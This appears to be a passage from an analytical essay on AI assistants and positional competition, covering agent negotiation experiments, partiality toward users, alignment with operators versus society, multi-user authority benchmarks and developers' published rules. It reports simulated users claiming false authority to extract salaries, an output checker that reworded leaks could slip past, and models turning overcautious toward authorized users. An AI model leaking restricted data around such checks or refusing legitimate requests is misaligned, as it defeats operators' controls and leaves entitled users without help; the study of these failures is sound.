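*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found signs of both effects on one platform. Access to an AI tool for cover letters raised applicants' callback rate. But the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%, and employers gave more weight to past work.

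That change is bad for someone who could write an excellent letter but has no work history. Help with applications can take away a newcomer's best chance to stand out, even if they get the same help as everyone else. But someone who is good at the job and bad at writing may benefit. Whether people with few options end up better off overall depends on which of these problems is more common among them.

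### When some people have a better agent

AI agents can also compete on people's behalf. *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 Anthropic employees, who let AI models buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. A model interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then negotiated with one another for a week without consulting the employees. Each employee had a budget of $100, and in the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

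The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants didn't know about this difference until they had completed a survey.

People with the stronger model made about two more deals on average. Among 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was.

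The price effects are mostly positional. When both sides have the stronger model, the seller's advantage and the buyer's nearly cancel, leaving a difference of only $0.23. The extra deals may be partly positional too. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The one that counted, where everyone had the stronger model, produced 186, and the other three averaged about 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three also used the stronger model throughout, but it shows no sign that giving everyone better agents increased trade.

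Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. The average was 4.05 for the stronger model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker model's. Among the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

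The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for the stronger model. Because 4 is the midpoint between unfairness to one side and unfairness to the other, deals that were unfair in opposite directions can average out to 4. The participants were also all volunteers from the same company. Still, it is plausible that someone who sells a bicycle for $38 never finds out that a better agent could have sold it for $65.

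Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine how such differences could affect society. They distinguish whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act for people instead of being tools that people use. Someone with many agents is therefore more like a manager with a large staff than a worker with a better computer. But the advantage of having more agents is limited because very similar agents tend to duplicate one another's work.

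Agents could also reduce inequality by filling in benefit forms for people who find them difficult, comparing prices, or warning about deceptive offers. Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to a useful agent, even if some people had better ones.

Giving everyone a basic agent would work well for options that don't depend on rank. If Ana's basic agent can get her a benefit she is entitled to, it doesn't matter that Ben's agent is better. Her agent would help her less in a contest. Suppose basic agents raise each of the ten applicants from one ticket to three, and Ben pays for a premium agent that triples his again. He then has nine of the 36 tickets, or a 25% chance, and the others have 8.3% each. These are the same chances as when nobody has an agent and the AI coaches one applicant.

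### Whom should the assistant help?

Refusing to help anyone with contests would avoid the wasted effort. But if Ben can afford a private coach, the assistant's refusal leaves everyone else with an 8.3% chance. The policy makes more sense when no one can get help elsewhere, such as during a supervised exam.

Helping everyone in the same way avoids favouritism, but it reduces existing advantages only if it does proportionally more for people who start with less. Suppose Ana has one ticket and the nine other applicants have three each, perhaps because their schools coached them. Her chance is 3.6% and theirs is 10.7%. If the assistant triples everyone's tickets, the chances stay the same. If it instead gives each person two more tickets, Ana's chance rises to 6.3% and theirs falls to 10.4%.

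Helping only Ana would give all ten applicants a 10% chance with a tenth of the effort. She would gain 6.4 percentage points, and the others would lose 0.7 each. This seems the best policy when the assistant knows who is at a disadvantage and the disadvantage isn't a lack of ability. It is harder to defend if Ana has fewer tickets because she would be worse at the job. Her patients would then lose out too, and the assistant would do better to teach her nursing. The assistant would also need to know how much help the other applicants have had, which it may be unable to check if it talks to each person separately.

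An assistant that advises many applicants can also spread them across openings. Suppose it advises ten people and there are two equally good jobs. If it sends all ten to the same job, each has a 10% chance and the other job stays empty. If it sends five to each, everyone has a 20% chance and both employers hire someone. In the Danish trial, advice that did this might have kept more of its value as more people received it.

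Spreading people out is harder when one job is better. Suppose everyone values one job at 10 units and the other at 4. If five people apply for each, those applying for the better job can expect 10 ÷ 5 = 2 units, while the others can expect 0.8. Anyone applying for the worse job would do better by switching, so the assistant could maintain this split only by persuading or misleading them. If seven apply for the better job and three for the other, they can expect about 1.4 and 1.3 units, and nobody gains by switching. The assistant could then tell everyone how many others were applying, and they would still have good reason to follow its advice.

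### Could lowering the top help?

Taking away an option of Ben's that nobody else will use usually does nothing for Ana, which makes the levelling-down objection persuasive. Brighouse and Swift argue that positional goods are different. If the AI withdraws Ana's coaching, her chance falls from 25% to 10%, but each of the other nine applicants gains 1.7 percentage points. Someone who cares only about the worse-off, and not about equality itself, could therefore support withdrawing the coaching. Harry Brighouse (2004), in *More on Positional Goods*, adds that the value of fair competition could justify levelling down, but accepts that an unfair contest may leave some people better off overall.

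Tyssedal rejects the claim that levelling down positional goods always helps those with less. Suppose ten people want three attractive jobs, and employers hire the three with the most education. If the government halves the gaps in education without changing anyone's rank, the same three people get the jobs. If it removes the gaps entirely, education no longer helps anyone get one of the three jobs, and employers have to choose in some other way, which might favour the same people.

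The disagreement depends partly on how the contest works. Tyssedal is right that smaller gaps change nothing where only rank matters. But reducing the lead helps everyone behind where a larger lead gives a larger chance, as in the draw with tickets. Drissen reports a similar distinction by the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar. In a housing market, for example, it matters how much more other people can spend, as well as how many of them can spend more.

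The prospects of the seven people who had no chance also depend on what replaces the old contest. A lottery would give each of them a 30% chance of an attractive job. That is a substantial gain, though Tyssedal considers the mere possibility of doing better under a new method too slight to count as a benefit. If employers chose through family connections instead, the seven might still have no chance.

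A further reply is that helping some people get ahead may also benefit others. Christopher Freiman argues that inequality in education may lead to new industries, and so to more and better jobs for people with less education. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman also opposes limits on school spending, arguing that rich families' spending on their own children can benefit poorer ones. Cass accepts that this can happen but doubts that every advantage of an elite eventually helps the poor, and notes that the supply of jobs may stay fixed for a long time.

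The argument for an assistant holding back is strongest when its help would only move someone ahead of others. Society may lose very little if the assistant declines to polish one applicant's interview answers. It would be much harder to justify refusing to teach medicine to a student who is already ahead, even though the refusal would improve other students' chances of a place at a good hospital.

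### More than one way through

In *Bottlenecks* (2014), the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin argues that making a contest fairer is often less useful than making people's lives depend less on it. A bottleneck, such as a single exam that determines who can enter every good career, is a narrow place people must pass through to reach many valued goals. Societies can help more people through it or open ways around it.

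Cass describes several ways to make education matter less in the contest for jobs. Employers could consider only the qualifications that a job requires. They could also accept evidence other than education. In Sweden, for instance, people have reached high political office through experience in the labour movement, while in some other countries nearly everyone in such positions has an elite education. Brighouse and Swift also mention assigning jobs by lottery and making jobs more equally interesting, so that less depends on winning.

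New ways to qualify for a position don't necessarily create more positions. If ten people still want one job, a second way to qualify changes who might get it but not how many can. Applicants can also end up pursuing both qualifications, such as a degree and a portfolio of work. Fishkin therefore also wants people to have more varied goals, and fewer of the things they value to depend on competition. People who want different things may not have to compete with each other.

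An assistant that works for applicants can mostly tell them about routes that already exist, such as an apprenticeship that leads to the same career as a degree. An assistant that helps an employer screen applications can recommend accepting a work sample in place of a degree. If the employer agrees, applicants without degrees gain a route that coaching could not have given them.

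## Users, bystanders and who sets the weights

An assistant may work for an employer screening job applications or for an applicant polishing one. P, leximin and the sum of bits all count everyone equally, so an assistant following any of them would neglect its own user whenever a stranger had the stronger claim, and few people would hire it. The alternative is partiality, which gives the user's options more weight than other people's.

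An assistant can be strongly partial to its user and still avoid some of the harm that comes from giving bystanders no weight. Suppose again that it can free its user by pushing a box, which gives the user 2 bits and takes 1 from a bystander, or by pulling it, which gives the user 1.9 bits and takes nothing from the bystander. If the assistant counts the user's bits five times as much as the bystander's, pushing scores 10 − 1 = 9 and pulling scores 9.5, so it pulls. It would push only if it counted the user's bits more than ten times as much.

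### The case for partiality

The argument for favouring the user has four premises:

1. The user has agreed to have the assistant act for them.
2. The user must trust the assistant with private matters to get good help.
3. The user, or someone on their behalf, pays for the help.
4. The assistant knows more about the user's situation than about anyone else's.

Consent creates special duties in other roles too, such as a lawyer's duties to a client. But an agreement binds only the people who made it. A nurse's consent can explain why a robot owes her more help, such as fetching her supplies before anyone else's. It can't justify the robot blocking a patient's way and leaving the patient worse off, because the nurse can't agree to that on the patient's behalf.

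The argument from trust is strong, because Ana will stop telling her assistant about her debts if it might use that information to help a landlord find a richer tenant. But trust may require only confidentiality and honest advice, as with doctors, who keep their patients' secrets but still treat the most urgent cases first.

Payment entitles people only to what the seller had a right to sell. Ben can buy ten hours of an assistant's time from a company, but not the corridor outside his door, which the company doesn't own. Payment also directs help to people with money, who often have many options already. Defenders of partiality can reply that the same is true of lawyers and tutors, and that redistributive taxes are a better remedy than disloyal assistants. This reply is reasonable where such taxes exist.

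Knowing the user better is no reason to give the user extra weight. Suppose an hour of help would add four options for a user the assistant knows well, or one for a stranger. An impartial assistant that added up options would still choose the user. Knowing little about bystanders is a reason for more care, since the assistant may not notice when it harms them.

### The case for impartiality

The basic argument for impartiality is that an option's value to a person doesn't depend on whether they are the AI's user or a bystander. Whether a person has an assistant, and how good it is, often depends on luck or wealth.

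If a system with millions of users works equally hard for two tenants who want the same flat, its efforts may cancel out. People who didn't know which tenant they would be might well prefer a rule that avoided the contest.

However, an assistant that applied impartiality to every request would work poorly in practice. Suppose Ana asks for help with her application for a flat, and the assistant holds back because Ben needs the flat more. It would have to rely on what Ben had told it in private, and Ana could switch to a rival assistant, which would leave Ben no better off.

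Impartiality also gives the system a great deal of discretion, because it must judge what is best for everyone. OpenAI rejects this role for its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command instead.

### Alignment with an operator and alignment with society

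Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation running it, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man runs a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, and he leaves it running after learning that it is increasing political polarization. The system is directly aligned because it does what he wants, but it is socially misaligned.

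The gap between the two comes from externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them. Bystander disempowerment is one example. Korinek and Balwit don't think society should eliminate every externality. When one company's AI wins customers from another, the rival loses, but most societies permit this because competition benefits consumers. Social alignment requires only a balance of benefits and harms that society would choose.

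Finding out what society would choose is difficult. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining people's rankings avoids all such problems unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, which ranks only the choices on which people generally agree.

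A partial ordering would settle some of the cases above. Nearly everyone would agree that an assistant shouldn't shut a bystander in a corner when its user gains nothing from it, but people probably wouldn't agree on whether Ana's third option matters more than Ben's ninth. Agreement can therefore rule out the worst plans, but it can't supply a complete set of weights.

### Loyal assistants under impartial rules

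One way to combine the two ideas is to let each assistant be loyal to its user within rules that treat everyone impartially. In court, each side's lawyer argues only for that side, but both lawyers must follow rules against lying and hiding evidence. Similarly, Ana's assistant could write her the best honest application it can without asking whether Ben needs the flat more, but it couldn't invent a reference or report false problems with Ben's application.

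Korinek and Balwit describe a simple arrangement in which society regulates operators and operators control their systems. This works only if operators obey the rules and their systems do what the operators intend. When either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit favour applying rules directly to the AI. This can also make violations easier to detect. For example, testing a lending algorithm for bias is easier than testing the separate decisions of many loan officers.

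Rules can also become outdated. Korinek and Balwit point out that when surveillance took a lot of labour, governments had to save it for important targets, so a law against watching everyone would have been redundant. AI removed that limit. Similarly, a building may have no rule against reserving every meeting room a month ahead because no human assistant would have bothered.

Good rules for individual assistants don't make the overall result fair if some people have weaker assistants or none. In court, someone without a lawyer can lose to a well-represented opponent even though everyone followed the rules. A two-level system therefore needs both limits on what each assistant may do and some guarantee of help for people who would otherwise have none.

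### Taking options away and failing to add them

The most important of these limits might be that the duty not to take options away is stronger than the duty to add new ones. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide leave behind one person they could have saved. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people accept the first and reject the second, although in both, one person dies and five live.

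None of the aggregation rules makes this distinction, because they consider only the options people end up with. Suppose Ben would have 3 bits and Ana 2 without Ben's delivery robot. The robot can follow one of three plans:

| Plan | Ben | Ana | Sum | Gains minus twice the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Ana's corridor to save time | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Take the longer way round | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
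| Spend the time clearing Ana's corridor | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

All three plans are equally good when judged by the sum of bits. If losses count double, blocking the corridor becomes the worst plan and the other two remain tied. A loyal robot could then break the tie in Ben's favour and take the longer way. Ana would have one bit fewer than the robot could have given her, but the robot would have taken nothing from her.

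The table separates taking from failing to add, even when a single plan does both, by comparing each person's position under the plan with their position if the assistant were absent. The plan has taken something from Ana if she is below that level, and has only failed to add if she is at that level but could have been above it.

This test still needs a way to measure one person's losses, because their total in bits can stay the same even if they lose something important, such as Ana's only route to the clinic. Counting every lost option as a violation would be too strict, since even moving a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday removes an option. One compromise is to use the total for most options but protect a short list of essential ones unless the person agrees to give them up.

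A duty not to take options away can also preserve an unfair plan. Suppose an assistant schedules a workshop that would otherwise be closed, and its first timetable gives Ben eight hours a week and Ana two. Changing to five each would give Ana three more hours and take three from Ben. If losses from the current timetable count double, the change scores 3 − 6 = −3, so the assistant keeps the unfair timetable. If losses are instead measured against a closed workshop, neither timetable takes anything from anyone, so the change is not penalized.

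A strict ban on losses becomes unworkable when many people are involved. If a plan gives each of 10,000 bystanders an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an option, the chance that nobody loses anything is only about 1 in 22,000. Giving losses extra weight is more practical than banning them, but then somebody has to decide how much.

### Ranking users by authority

Some systems already set weights by giving users different levels of authority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, the 2026 study of 26 models described earlier, represents the general problem as maximizing

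w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + …

Each U measures how well an action serves one user, and each w is that user's weight. The weights come from outside the model, so it doesn't have to determine whose interests matter more.

Yang and colleagues created fictional employees with authority levels from 1 to 10. Interns have level 1, managers 6 and chief executives up to 10. In the first test, the model receives everyone's instructions and must choose which to follow. When instructions conflict, the higher-ranked user always wins, however much the others would gain. This is almost the reverse of leximin, because it gives absolute priority to the person with the most authority instead of the person with the fewest options.

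In the second test, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, while simulated users try to get it, sometimes by claiming false authority. The model must also answer people who are entitled to the information. The third test asks the model to arrange a meeting, giving everyone equal weight but requiring a time that suits everyone whose attendance is essential. All scores are out of 100:

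| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorized users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
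| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3 had the best average, but it still failed to arrange a valid meeting about one time in five. In 368 scenarios with conflicting instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to meet a top-ranked user's requirement 33% of the time, GPT-5.2 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. Models also protected confidential information less well in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

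Users could also get less help when other people were present. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5 for serving authorized users when they were alone with it, but about 60 when others were in the conversation. The three other models in this comparison also served users better one-on-one. A model that has to resist one user's manipulation can become too cautious about another user's legitimate request.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority came from responsibility for the task. Three of four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points. It seems to have partly favored senior people by default. The researchers stress that their hierarchy is "not a recommendation". They think that authority should come from an explicit policy, based on factors such as ownership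 or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

### Enforcing the weights outside the model

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses ordinary software around the model to enforce authority and privacy. One component looks up what each user is allowed to see. Another plans how to treat each user, and the model then answers each person in a separate conversation. Finally, a checker blocks any answer containing information the recipient is not allowed to see.

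The system converts authority levels into weights with a formula that designers can choose, so the organisation chart alone does not determine the weights. Suppose a chief executive has level 10, a junior engineer level 2 and an intern level 1. If weights are proportional to these levels, the executive gets 77% of the weight, the engineer 15% and the intern 8%. If they are proportional to the squares of the levels, the executive gets 95%, the engineer 4% and the intern 1%.

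Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on two of the tasks from the earlier study. None of the models leaked restricted information, but the checker blocks the same strings of text that the researchers count as leaks. An answer that gave away a salary in different words could pass both the checker and the test.

The gains in following instructions are more convincing. When users' instructions were compatible, accuracy with a GPT model rose from 42% to 91%. It had already reached 83% before the checker asked for corrections, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system. When instructions conflicted, accuracy on the top-ranked users' requests rose from 31% to 78%. But average success across all users in these conflicts was only 14% to 18%, depending on the model, because lower-ranked users' requests mostly went unmet. Better enforcement means the system follows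 its ranking of users more reliably, even if that ranking is unfair.

### Developers' published rules

The companies that train language models also publish rules about whom their models should obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses using its models, then instructions from users. The highest-ranked rules required models to avoid contributing to catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. OpenAI also promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or to undermine human autonomy. These limits protect bystanders from serious harm but don't determine how much weight a model should give to lesser harms, such as a blocked corridor.

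That version put all users at the same level, where a later instruction overrides an earlier one. This makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if Ana and Ben both ask for the same room in a shared conversation, the rule, taken literally, favours whoever typed last.

OpenAI reorganised the document on October 29, 2026, and revised its guidance on side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The new version is built around five values for models: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and showing care. Supporting human agency is close to the aim of option expansion, but naming it as a value doesn't determine whose agency comes first when one person's conflicts with another's.

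Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets operators, the businesses that build services with Claude, decide how to prioritise several users. For example, one user might have authority over a project's design and another over its budget. Claude should treat third parties with care and shouldn't harm or deceive them on a user's behalf. Anthropic also gives Claude a special responsibility not to cause harm itself, and a much more limited role in preventing harm it hasn't been asked to address. This resembles the distinction between taking options away and failing to add them.

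Anthropic is more specific about concentrated power. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether people are acting openly. This rule could cover a plan that P would approve, in which one person becomes far more powerful while nobody else immediately loses anything.

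### Who should choose the weights?

When an assistant that maximizes P has ten hours to give either to Ana or to her nine neighbours, raising the inequality-aversion parameter ξ from 1.8 to 1.9 is enough to move all ten hours to Ana. The ten residents might therefore reasonably want a say in the choice of ξ.

Developers are in the best position to put such a choice into practice, and they currently write most of the rules. In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw objects that Anthropic chose the experts and the values, while affected communities had no power to decide. Even a well-meaning developer could get this wrong. Korinek and Balwit warn that a perfect altruist becomes a dictator by acting on a mistaken idea of what society wants.

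Publishing the rules helps outsiders criticise them but doesn't let anyone enforce them. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as an alignment tool, not a source of legal liability. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that it contains no rights or safeguards for users and no procedure for resolving conflicts between its aims. This overstates the lack of safeguards, since Anthropic does limit what operators can make Claude do to users. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. But if Claude fails to do this, the user has no formal way to appeal. To choose the weights legitimately, developers would need to publish them, give reasons, let outsiders test the system and accept an independent body's decisions on complaints.

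Operators often know more than AI developers about local roles. For example, a hospital knows which nurse is responsible for a ward, and OpenAI doesn't. In 2025, OpenAI justified giving businesses broad latitude by arguing that those with overly restrictive rules would be less competitive. That argument works for customers who can leave, but a hospital patient can't easily go elsewhere. If operators choose the weights, they should have to tell people what authority each person has, and give both users and bystanders a way to object.

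Users could each choose how much weight their own assistant gives to other people. This respects their freedom, but the people who lose out under a selfish setting have no say in it. Users could instead vote on a common setting. A vote on ξ alone would usually produce a stable answer. If everyone prefers values of ξ closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's choice beats every alternative in a majority vote, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948.

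Voting on individual shares is much less stable. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara vote on how to divide ten hours:

| Division | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Ana and Clara prefer Y to X, Ben and Clara prefer Z to Y, and Ana and Ben prefer X to Z. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to another, and whoever decides when to stop voting can decide the result. For this reason, it seems better for a group to vote on a general rule than on each member's share. Bystanders would need votes or representatives too. Even when the vote is on a general rule, people who already know they have many options may vote for a low ξ.

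Public bodies can represent people who never use the assistant, and they can enforce their decisions. Korinek and Balwit suggest assessing an AI system's effects on society, much as governments assess the environmental effects of a new road, and taxing harmful effects that don't justify a ban. But they expect larger groups to agree on less, so a national law would probably be better at setting minimum protections than at choosing one value of ξ for every household and hospital. Governments can also abuse these powers, for instance by giving their own supporters more weight, so courts would need to be able to review their choices.

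In a sensible division of these powers, public bodies would protect essential options and limit how much an assistant may take from bystanders. Within those limits, organisations could set priorities for their own users, and groups of equals could choose a common rule. Regulators would also need to inspect the weights, which is difficult when the weights exist only as tendencies in a trained model and much easier when they are numbers in a separate program, as in *Harness-MU*.
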